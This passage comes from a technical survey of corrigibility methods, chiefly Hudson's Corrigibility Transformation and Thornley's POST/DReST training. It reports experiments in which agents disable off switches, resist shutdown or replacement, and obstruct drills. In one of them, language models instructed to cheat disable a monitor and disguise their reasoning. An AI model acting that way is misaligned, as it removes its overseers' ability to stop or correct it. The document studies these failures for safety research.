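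Developers already use such weights when they train a model on answers from an older version of it or from another source. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) tapers these weights to speed up learning and keep it stable, and reports gains on mathematics problems. But tapering limits the correction, so interruptions would still have some effect. The method also deals with answers that a different policy wrote, not with people overriding a policy partway through its work.

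Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, apply Langlois and Everitt's model to language models. They argue that standard training produces models that are optimal only for the unmodified task and therefore tend to ignore interventions, which seems to favour interruptibility. They consider this a defect because the interventions they study are suggestions from a partner in a group puzzle, and a good collaborator should use the helpful ones. Their remedy adds a training penalty that grows with the difference between the model's likely answers under its ordinary prompt and its likely answers under the same prompt with a statement added that the suggestion won't help.

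A learning rule that ignored interventions would help with drills, but the argument gives little reason to expect this. Part of the argument concerns training on fixed comparisons between answers, where being stopped never lowers a run's reward. A suggestion is also text that the model reads before it replies, whereas a drill takes away the chance to act. A2C's behaviour on the off-switch grid is more relevant evidence, because A2C is a policy-gradient method that was interrupted during training, and it learned to press the button.

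Çağatan and Zhao's experiments include no equally direct test on a language model. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on four of the grids, but not on the off-switch one. In the closest of the four, the ordinary reward deducts 30 points for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts them. The largest model reached an ordinary reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. A method that assigns credit to individual steps did no better in tests with smaller models. GRPO would probably favour the button on the off-switch grid too, if the model sometimes tried it, because the route through the button earns far more ordinary reward on average.

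Other recent work uses the word *interruptible* to describe how well a model handles an interruption, rather than whether training teaches it to avoid one. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut models off while they were reasoning or gave them new information partway through, and found that performance fell by up to 60% when the information came late. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web agents can adapt when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request.

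Current guidance doesn't rely on the learning rule either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. Such a mechanism can stop a policy regardless of what it has learned, but it doesn't prevent a policy trained on its total reward from drifting towards work that operators seldom interrupt. The warehouse robot drifted in this way without touching its off switch.

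## Rewarding a policy as though it had refused correction

Q-learning disregards interruptions only if its training data keep them separate from the task, which is hard to arrange for an agent that knows it has an off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a reward for such agents. The operators give the agent a way to refuse a stop without penalty. They then reward each action with the value it was predicted to have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and its 2026 conference version adds results about overrides partway through an action and an experiment on language models.

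### A button that asks

In an earlier forum post, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson compares the change to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any request that arrives while it acts. Hudson builds the reward in four steps:

1. Reward each action immediately with its predicted total value under the original goal, and set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares about nothing later. The agent still resists stops at this point, because an action that blocks a stop has a higher predicted value.
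2. Let the agent refuse requests at no cost. It now has no reason to give up work to prevent a request, because refusing achieves the same thing for free.
3. Pay the agent the value of refusing even if it accepts. It is now indifferent between the two.
4. Add a small bonus, δ (delta), for accepting.

The result is

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) if the agent refuses

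Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under its original goal if it takes action a in situation s, refuses any request to stop, and keeps pursuing that goal. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks, so it gains nothing by causing a request.

Suppose an agent can take a direct route worth 10 points or an 8-point detour that passes a button that disables the off switch. On the direct route, operators ask it to stop half the time, and a stopped agent earns nothing. Let δ be 1.

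| Choice | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Detour, accept | 8 | 9 |

An agent that couldn't refuse to stop would compare 5 points for the direct route with 8 for the detour to the button, and take the detour. Once it can refuse, the direct route is worth 10, so going to press the button loses two points. The transformed reward still ranks the direct route higher and makes accepting better than refusing, so the agent takes the direct route and stops when someone asks. In theory, any positive bonus for accepting works, because it raises the value of both routes equally.

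As with a compensatory reward, the agent loses nothing by stopping. But it receives this reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out, when nobody knows whether a request will come, so it has no incentive to manage the news. Under Hudson's reward, the coin-watching agent described by Soares and colleagues expects 5 points whether or not it builds an arm to press its own button after tails, so building the arm is wasted effort.

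### Rollback as a change of goal

Hudson treats shutdown and rollback as the same kind of event. Shutting an agent down changes its goal to shutting down immediately, and changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting it down and starting a different agent. The updates that operators can request in the forum post include replacement by a trusted policy, such as a rollback.

Suppose the operators in the running example, instead of holding the two-hour drill, roll the agent back at hour 20 to a version that completes four tasks an hour. The agent then completes 100 + 80 = 180 tasks, compared with 190 after a drill. The transformed reward uses neither total. It is 200 + δ if the agent works normally and 199 + δ if it gives up a task to obstruct either procedure. The operators don't have to estimate how well the older version would do, which a compensatory reward would require.

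Some updates help the agent with its original goal, for instance by making it faster. For these updates, Hudson replaces the value of refusing with the value of either refusing or accepting, whichever is higher, so the agent keeps any reason it had to seek the upgrade. After a rollback, however, the older version may resist the next request if it never had the transformed reward.

Quarantine fits less neatly because it removes the agent's access without changing its goal. Operators would probably have to define it as another request that the agent can refuse.

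The reward covers only requests that arrive through channels the operators have designated, such as a set of buttons, a code phrase or a timer. The agent can still resist anyone who tries to change it by other means. Hudson intends this, because an agent that accepted every shutdown or change, whatever the cause, would be easy for an adversary to manipulate. If developers train the model during a run, they must also make those updates through a designated channel, or the agent has a reason to avoid them.

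### The theorem and what it leaves out

Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the agent's best actions would stay the same even if proper requests had no effect on its goal in some or all situations. An agent with such a goal never acts in order to avoid a request.

The main theorem covers every goal that places no intrinsic value on preventing updates. Hudson proves that the transformed version of such a goal is corrigible and that, until the first request, an agent with the transformed goal performs as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. The second result also requires that the world doesn't respond to which goal the agent has.

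The transformed reward depends only on what happens if the agent refuses, so the agent can't change any action's reward by making requests ineffective. If refusing carries no penalty, the best action for an agent that refuses is also the best action under the original goal.

However, people may well respond to an agent's goal. Hudson expects them to cooperate more with an agent that accepts correction, which would help the agent. But they could also make its work harder. For example, a colleague who dislikes a project has more reason to ask the agent to stop if it will comply.

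Thorstad objects that some technical fixes for the shutdown problem sacrifice a lot of performance. Hudson's theorem rules out such a loss only until someone makes a request. This matters for drills because the agent goes back to work afterwards. Like an agent with an exact credit, Hudson's agent plans as if no stop will come. It would start the four-hour batch an hour before a drill that is sure to happen, and finish four fewer tasks than if it had worked normally. The theorem doesn't count those four tasks as lost performance.

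The transformed reward also applies only during training, so an owner who ranks versions by finished tasks will still favour those that obstruct drills. Ranking them by predicted value instead would favour versions whose predictions are too high.

### Overrides partway through an action

Some updates take effect after the agent finishes its current action, but an emergency stop may have to cut it off. Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if it also gives the agent no reason to avoid such overrides, and proves that the transformed goal has this property.

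Few other goals do. Hudson proves that if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, an interruptible goal must be non-consequentialist, meaning that it rewards the choice of an action and not the state that the action leads to. The richness condition requires that for every action a there is an action a′ such that

total difference between a and a′ in the probabilities of uninterrupted outcomes < probability of an interruption under a′

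So the agent can always find an action that resembles action *a* when nobody interrupts but has a comparatively high chance of an interruption. If the reward depends on results, that chance can affect which action is best. Under this condition, a reward that simply counts finished tasks cannot make an agent fully interruptible.

The transformed goal is non-consequentialist only in a narrow sense. The agent's reward doesn't depend on the actual results of its action, because the agent receives the reward before those results occur. But the reward includes a prediction of the results, so the agent still plans for them.

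Rewarding the agent early also removes a reason for it to tamper with its own goal or the value estimate. By the time it could change either, it would already have the only reward it cares about. This argument depends on the discount factor of 0. An agent that had learned to care about later rewards would want to keep running to collect them, including the bonuses. Hudson argues that a policy has to learn to care about the long term, so one trained only on immediate rewards has no need to do so. That is plausible for a policy trained this way from the start, but less so for one already trained on long tasks.

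### Helpers

The basic transformation doesn't prevent the office agent from creating helpers that nobody can stop, because the agent still saves half a task by leaving out their stop function. Hudson's extension lets the agent also refuse requests on behalf of its helpers, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. The extension then penalizes the agent for creating any agent that isn't correctable, by more than it could gain from doing so.

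This penalty applies as soon as the agent creates the helper, not only after a stop, so nothing cancels it. The operators must recognise such an act, however, and Hudson gives no general definition of creating an agent, but suggests penalising the training of a neural network on an uncorrectable goal as a short-term approximation.

### Two gridworld experiments

Hudson tested the reward on an extended version of Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid. The agent has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down, to reach a goal worth 32 points. The tiles stand for a designated and an undesignated channel, and the agent can refuse a shutdown request only from the designated one. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a request from the designated one.

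Hudson compared five kinds of agent, with 64 training runs of each. The table gives the results with both tiles active.

| Agent | Runs in which it accepted shutdown | Runs in which it disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Bonus of 2 for shutting down | 4 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Bonus of 128 for shutting down | 6 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 of 64 | 40 of 64 |
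| Transformed reward | 57 of 64 | 2 of 64 |

With a 90% chance of a request per run, an agent that always accepted would shut down in about 58 of 64 runs, so the transformed agent accepted nearly every request. When the designated tile was inactive from the start, the transformed agent reached the goal in all 64 runs.

The results also support the idea behind step 2. An agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the designated tile, and a standard agent that could refuse seldom did.

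The failure of the large bonus is harder to interpret, because shutting down was worth 128 points and the goal only 32. All the agents had first practised on demonstrations that refused every request, and those with the large bonus apparently never learned to do otherwise. This shows that the transformed reward was easier to learn from in this setting, but it doesn't show that a large bonus creates the wrong incentive. In theory it does, since an agent that isn't stopped the first time should keep stepping back onto the tile until it is, but Hudson's agents didn't do this.

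The other experiment resembles a rollback. The agent earns a point for every fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picks an unripe fruit that someone is supervising, it has a 90% chance of being asked to hand over to a different policy, which picks only ripe fruit. Hudson trained each kind of agent 32 times and tested every trained agent on 1,024 random layouts.

The transformed agent accepted replacement in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was. The standard agent refused in about 95%. An agent that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit, much as the warehouse robot avoided outdoor work, and also picked fewer ripe fruit. An agent with a large bonus for accepting did nearly as well as the transformed one where fruit was plentiful, but accepted in only 74% of tests where it was scarce. It also often passed over a ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised one, as expected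 of an agent whose reward for being stopped is too large.

Both experiments used small networks in worlds with only a few ways to resist, where the value of refusing is easy to learn. They show that a policy can learn from the transformed reward, but they don't test whether the reward still works when an agent can invent a new way to avoid being stopped.

### Telling language models to leave a monitor on

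Hudson's language-model experiment involved no training or calculated rewards. Hudson gave the transformed goal to three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, as an instruction in the prompt. The models had to write code for tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so only code that cheats can pass. In the prompt, Hudson instructed them to cheat and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning, that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat, and that disguising their reasoning could help.

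Each model attempted 64 problems under each of three prompts. Two prompts gave the goal of passing the tests without getting caught, and one of these also offered a command that would disable the monitor. The third prompt offered the same command but gave the transformed goal. The table shows averages over the three models.

| | No way to disable the monitor | Could disable it | Could disable it, transformed goal |
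|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the task | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

With the transformed goal, the models disabled the monitor in two of 192 attempts (1.0%), down from 141 (73.4%). Without it, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, Kimi-K2.5 in 87.5% of attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B, which often declined to, in 32.8%. The monitor detected nearly all the cheating under every prompt. The rate of cheating stayed steady, which is part of the intended result, because the transformation should make the agent accept being stopped without changing its original goal, good or bad.

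But Hudson told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". An ordinary instruction to leave the monitor on, which Hudson didn't test, might have worked just as well. The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but not that they would adopt that goal under training or keep to it when an instruction conflicts with what training has rewarded.

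The decline in disguised reasoning may be better evidence, because the new goal didn't mention disguise, and a model acting as though it will switch the monitor off has no reason to disguise its reasoning. But the new goal also left out the words about not getting caught, and that alone could explain the decline.

One comparison even counts against step 2. Attempts at disguise didn't fall when Hudson offered a way to disable the monitor without penalty, though the offer should have made disguise pointless. Kimi-K2.5 made most of the attempts, and its rate rose from 42.3% to 46.6%. The model may have doubted that a command issued after it had finished reasoning would protect it, or it may have found disguise easy.

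### Learning what refusal is worth

The reward depends on a prediction of what happens after a refusal, but a well-trained agent almost never refuses, so there is little direct evidence for that prediction. Runs in which no request arrives supply much of the missing evidence. Accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome in those runs, so one run can train both the estimate for accepting and the estimate for refusing.

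Hudson still thinks some real refusals are necessary to keep the prediction accurate and to teach the agent that refusal works. Hudson suggests letting an agent that has accepted a request sometimes carry on anyway, less and less often as training proceeds. If one run in 20 has a drill and one acceptance in 20 fails like this, the agent experiences one refusal in 400 runs. Operators can let an agent carry on through a drill, but not through a stop for cause. A refused drill is also easy to predict, because if nobody reacts, it looks just like an undisturbed run. A refused stop for cause would probably lead to alarm and intervention, which the agent would have seen few examples of.

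Small errors in the prediction can lead the agent to obstruct the drill. In the running example, obstruction loses the agent one task in 200. The agent will therefore obstruct if the value estimate is more than one task too high for obstruction or more than one task too low for normal work.

A commenter on the forum post, Adrià, asked how the method could apply to language models, since developers usually train them with policy gradients rather than estimates of each action's value. Hudson replied that part of the network can estimate those values, and training can then favour actions with above-average estimates. For a language model, estimating the value of the situation before and after each action may be enough. So the method can work with policy gradients, but it needs a value estimate that GRPO doesn't produce.

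Adrià also objected that the agent has to learn its values in a setting where it can refuse, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson suggested starting from a pretrained model that already predicts the world well, and said the remaining danger applies to training advanced AI in general. This only partly answers the objection, because Hudson's method specifically requires an agent that can refuse. Drills are again easier, because operators can run them when a refusal would be harmless.

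Hudson and Adrià also disagreed about decision theory. Hudson assumed that agents choose actions based on what those actions cause, and expected training to produce such agents. Adrià doubted this, noting that current language models can reason in other ways and that training changes a whole policy instead of a single choice.

### When refusal isn't free

If the agent refuses a request, people may stop it some other way. Suppose they cut the power after half of all refusals on the direct route. The agent would then lose its 10 points in a quarter of runs, so the direct route would be worth 7.5 points under refusal. The detour is worth 8, so the agent goes back to pressing the button. In this example, the scheme fails when people cut the power after more than 40% of refusals.

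Operators can't easily do without such a backup. Under Hudson's scheme the agent keeps the ability to refuse, and only its training makes it accept. If the training fails, operators will need a switch that the agent can't refuse. But that switch is an undesignated channel, so the agent still has a reason to disable it. Hudson suggests that the agent will have less reason to do so if it expects people to try the designated channels first. That helps only partly, because the reward depends on what would follow a refusal, and that is when people would turn to the backup.

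Hudson's other suggestion is to predict the agent's value on the assumption that its refusal succeeds. This restores the direct route's value to 10. The method is safe if refusals fail only by a random draw that the agent can't influence. But if the agent can influence which refusals fail, it may again gain by manipulating what a successful refusal indicates about the work, for instance by making refusals fail only when the work is going badly.

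### Prevention at no cost, and harm before a stop

The scheme also assumes that the agent loses something by preventing a request. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the reward doesn't discourage prevention when the agent loses nothing by it, and advises operators to make sure the agent would lose something by disrupting their channels. In the running example, if the agent could obstruct a drill without losing a task, both options would be worth 200 + δ, and the reward would not favour compliance.

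The agent can also prevent a drill unintentionally while pursuing reward. The four-hour batch is worth 201 tasks under refusal, so the agent will prefer it to normal work. If operators hesitate to interrupt a long batch, the drill doesn't take place. Hudson recognises such side effects and suggests adding incentives for cautious actions.

The agent has no reason to repair a broken stop button either, because it earns the bonus for being willing to stop even if no request can reach it. It also has no reason to write fault reports that serve only to tell people when to stop it. Hudson notes that the transformation provides the obedience that Carey and Everitt require, but not their other conditions, that people stay informed and can stop the agent without harm. The original goal has to provide those conditions.

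An obedient agent can also do damage before anyone asks it to stop. Hudson gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is partway through taking over the world. With the transformed goal, it would stop if someone said "please stop". But it would still have begun the takeover, and it would continue if nobody noticed in time.

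## Training a policy to be neutral about how long it runs

Hudson's reward requires a prediction of what would follow a refusal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a scheme that doesn't need this prediction. Developers would train an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the history of a run up to shutdown. The agent would then do as much as it could in whatever time it had, but wouldn't give up anything to make the run longer or shorter.

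### What it means to lack a preference

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

Suppose the office agent's run can end at hour 20, with up to 100 tasks done, or at hour 40, with up to 200. A POST agent always chooses 100 tasks over 99 when both runs end at hour 20, and 200 over 199 when both end at hour 40. It chooses at random between 100 tasks by hour 20 and 200 by hour 40, and would still do so if the longer run yielded 300.

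If an agent is indifferent between two options, the smallest improvement to one makes it prefer that one, which is why a compensatory reward has to be exact. A POST agent, by contrast, has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, even when one of them is improved. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. The theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley, which show how easily agents come to prevent or cause shutdown, assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to a POST agent.

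### From no preference to no resistance

An agent that chose at random whether to resist a stop would be little use. Thornley argues that a POST agent would not do this once it was at work in an uncertain world:

1. Training gives the agent preferences only between runs of the same length.
2. The same pattern extends to gambles. Given three further conditions on consistent choice, the agent has no preference between gambles that lead to different lengths.
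3. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift the odds between things it has no preference between. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer who has no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.
4. Whatever the agent does, every length remains possible. Resisting a stop makes an early end unlikely, but not impossible. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that, whatever it observed, and would bet against that length at any odds.
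5. It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses it.
6. Resisting a stop nearly always costs time, energy or computation that the agent could have spent on its goal. An agent that never picks an option when it prefers another available one will therefore not resist.

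By the same reasoning, the agent won't accept a loss to cause a stop. In the table, operators want to stop the office agent at hour 20, and it completes one fewer task if it resists.

| | If stopped at hour 20 | If stopped at hour 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the stop | 100 tasks (90% likely) | 200 tasks (10% likely) | 110 |
| Resist the stop | 99 tasks (10% likely) | 199 tasks (90% likely) | 189 |

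An agent that maximises its average resists. A neutral agent compares 100 with 99 and 200 with 199, and allows the stop.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for short runs and another for long ones, such as an investment that pays off late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ u(X | l)

where u(X | l) is how good option X is if the run has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. A neutral agent leaves the probabilities out, so it acts as though it couldn't affect how long it runs. Developers can still make some lengths count for more than others through training.

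The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a prediction about what training produces. Thornley supports it with the example of a coffee-fetching agent that uses its user's money to bribe the barista for a particular one of two identical cups. Training for competence would remove that habit. This is plausible, but only experiments can show whether the same holds for shutdown.

### The DReST reward

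Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to produce POST. They call it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent works through a group of runs in identical surroundings, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In run i of the group, completing work worth c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

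- λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1.
- a is how often the agent has already chosen this run's length in the group.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the most the agent could earn in a run of this length.

The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had chosen them all equally often. The reward shrinks when the agent picks a length it has used more than that, and grows when it picks one it has used less. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, since completing 100 of 100 tasks in a short run earns as much as completing 200 of 200 in a long one.

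Take a group of three runs with λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent always completes all the work it can.

| Lengths chosen | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long, long | 1 | 0.949 | 0.9 | 2.849 |
| Long, long, short | 1 | 0.949 | 1.111 | 3.060 |
| Long, short, long | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 3.054 |
| Long, short, short | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 3.054 |

An agent with a memory could plan its sequence of run lengths. An agent without a memory does best to choose the length by tossing a coin before each run, which earns 3.004 on average, compared with 2.849 for always choosing the same length. The agent also has an incentive to work well, because finishing half the tasks halves the reward at either length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any group of two or more runs, a policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible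 within each.

DReST suits policy-gradient methods, which can learn to choose at random, but not standard Q-learning, which settles on the action with the highest estimated value. It therefore suits the methods developers use on language models, for which safe interruptibility is little help.

### Neutrality, Usefulness and the gridworld results

Thornley and colleagues measure the two halves of POST separately. Their Neutrality score records how evenly a policy π spreads its choices over the lengths L (it shares its name with the condition above but measures something narrower):

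Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90-to-10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The other measure compares the work done, C, with the best possible for the length chosen:

Usefulness(π) = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

An agent runs for 20 hours half the time, finishing 80 of a possible 100 tasks, and for 40 hours the other half, finishing all 200 possible tasks. Its Usefulness is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that always stopped at hour 20 with all 100 tasks finished would score 1, so an agent can have perfect Usefulness even when the total number of tasks it finishes is low.

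In the main test of the 2024 paper, a small grid held coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a button that extended the run from four moves to eight. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they hadn't. They learned to do this about as quickly as the ordinary agents learned their behavior.

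Developers often won't know m exactly, so Thornley and colleagues also left it out and varied the value of the coin on one side from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that picks the same length 89% of the time still reaches it.

These agents memorized a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with designs not used in training. They used two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. In the test by Leike and colleagues, an agent trained with A2C learned to disable the off switch.

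| Training | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents still chose lengths at random on new grids, though not perfectly. For comparison, a 79-to-21 split between two lengths scores 0.74. The DReST agents also had higher Usefulness than the ordinary agents on the new grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids.

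### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids. They then gave it prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. A model trained with an ordinary reward did so in 91% of cases, and the DReST model did so in 47%. The 47% figure is hard to interpret because the rate would also be near 50% for a model that had merely learned to answer at random.

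A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts described office tasks and offered a good and a bad result for a short run and for a long one. In the new test, the models could give up points to change the odds of shutdown. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech had a 60% chance of being stopped early and scoring 4, and a 40% chance of being stopped late and scoring 9. It could cut the chance of an early stop to 30%, but would then score one point less whether it was stopped early or late. This trade raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximiser would accept it and a neutral agent would not.

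| Model | Chance of choosing the longer run | Chance of paying to influence shutdown | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after DReST | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after DReST | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so random answering can't explain these results. The results support Thornley's third premise, because the training never involved giving something up to change the odds. But Neutrality requires a zero chance of taking such an opportunity. An agent with an independent 29.7% chance of taking each opportunity would have an 83% chance of taking at least one of five.

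Further controls suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at both lengths, and was close to indifferent when doing so left its score unchanged. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. It may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone", which would be enough for drills but isn't what the theory describes. Both models were answering multiple-choice questions about an imagined shutdown, which is very different from resisting a real one during a task.

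### Recklessness and tiny chances

An agent that ignores how its actions affect the length of its run will take risks that get it shut down. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. The chance of early shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. If it keeps running, it earns another $100. Honest work is therefore worth $100 on average and theft $3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

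Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people stop it, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft itself. That works for harm people notice in time and can undo. The prospect of being stopped also doesn't deter a neutral agent from anything.

Because a neutral agent leaves out the probabilities of different run lengths, it may prepare for a long run even when a stop is almost certain. Suppose operators order the office agent to stop at hour 20, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the order gets lost and the agent runs on to hour 40. The agent has time either to write handover notes, worth two tasks if it stops, or to set up a job worth three tasks if it doesn't. An agent that maximises the expected number of tasks writes the notes. A neutral agent that weights both lengths equally compares 2 + 0 with 0 + 3 and sets up the job. Developers could give long runs less weight,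 but they fix the weights in training, before anyone knows when an order will come. An agent trained to give hour 40 little weight would also neglect it in weeks when nobody planned a stop.

The same disregard for probability makes resistance feeble where Neutrality fails to rule it out. Thornley considers an agent that would take surviving a stop as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips afterwards:

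| | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if it runs on | Chance of running on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the stop | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 10.01% |

With equal weights, the agent picks the last option because 0 + 11 is the largest sum. It therefore resists, but resisting raises its chance of continuing to run by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Thornley also expects the case to be rare, because surviving after *allowing* a stop would be favorable evidence too, suggesting that people are willing to let the agent work.

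Neutral agents can also manage the news, as the coin-watching agent did. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent builds a robot that will resist shutdown only if a coin toss goes well. Good outcomes then make up more of the long runs, so the average for long runs rises from $2.50 to $3.33 although the agent does no better work. Thornley considers this a minor problem because the agent has to commit before the toss. After the toss, resisting would again have a downside and gain the agent nothing it cares about.

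### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents can perform arbitrarily badly. If a button extends a run and lets the agent collect more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, however many coins there are. The office agent, choosing at random between 20 and 40 hours, would average 150 tasks instead of 200. If the longer run yielded 2,000 tasks, the agent would average 1,050 and still score 1 for Usefulness.

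The agent chooses a run length at random only in training, where the lengths on offer are definite. In deployment, the lengths are uncertain and the agent acts as if it can't change them, so it keeps working and makes long-term plans. Neutrality still sacrifices some useful work. If asking for an extension meant giving up one task and was likely to add a hundred, a neutral agent wouldn't ask. The same unwillingness to give up tasks for more time keeps it from resisting a stop, so training can't remove that unwillingness without also making the agent more likely to resist. Operators can avoid much of the loss by deciding for themselves how long each run should last.

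Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, they will be better off for not having paid. The tax-dodger is wrong because paying lowers the chance of jail. Thornley anticipates this objection with a similar case, in which a stranger asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The car's owner would be wrong to refuse on the same grounds, because they prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This difference shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because the agent's owner usually does prefer the longer run.

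Thorstad also argues, more broadly, that developers may accept this drawback because they have overestimated how strongly agents will resist shutdown. Neutrality is meant as a safeguard against agents whose other goals turn out wrong, so its value depends on how likely agents are to have such goals. It also depends on POST being easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects it to be, because the condition is simple and anyone can observe how long a run lasted, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

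### Drills, rollback and quarantine

DReST leaves stops in the record. A run that ends at hour 20 still counts as a run with 100 tasks, but the policy would have earned no more reward by running longer.

If the agent resumes after a two-hour drill, the "length" of its run has to be defined. If length means the time until the final shutdown, runs with and without the drill both last 40 hours. The agent then prefers the 200 tasks it completes without the drill to the 190 it completes with it, and will accept some loss to avoid the drill. If length means the time until the first stop signal, the two runs differ in length and the agent has no preference between them. Thornley's argument allows the second definition, since shutdown can be defined as the arrival of a specific signal.

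Under the second definition, a neutral agent also prepares for drills. If it gives equal weight to drilled and undisturbed runs, it turns down the four-hour batch, as an agent does under causal indifference. A penalty for helpers that keep running after a stop also remains in effect, whereas a compensatory reward would cancel it.

The recorded score needs the same adjustment as the reward. If the owner divides each total by the best possible total for that kind of run, compliance scores 190/190 = 1 and obstruction scores 199/200 = 0.995. A rough estimate of the best possible total is good enough for training but not for this comparison. If the owner thinks a drilled run could have yielded 192 tasks, compliance scores 190/192 = 0.990 and obstruction again scores higher.

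As with Hudson's reward, operators have to make sure that the agent gives up something when it postpones a drill. DReST rewards an agent for choosing the longer run half the time, so a neutral agent may well postpone a drill if it loses nothing by doing so. Qwen's near-indifference in the control where it lost nothing by exerting influence suggests the same.

Rollback fits the scheme only in part. If operators send the stop signal before they start the older version, the newer one has no reason to give up tasks to make the rollback earlier or later. But its goal may still count the tasks that its replacement finishes. In that case, the rollback at hour 20 described earlier, to a version that completes four tasks an hour, gives a total of 180. If the agent can give up one task to persuade the operators to restore a version that completes 4.5 an hour, the total is 99 + 90 = 189. Both runs have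 the same length, so Neutrality doesn't prevent the persuasion. If operators swap the versions without a stop signal, Neutrality doesn't even prevent the agent from resisting the swap.

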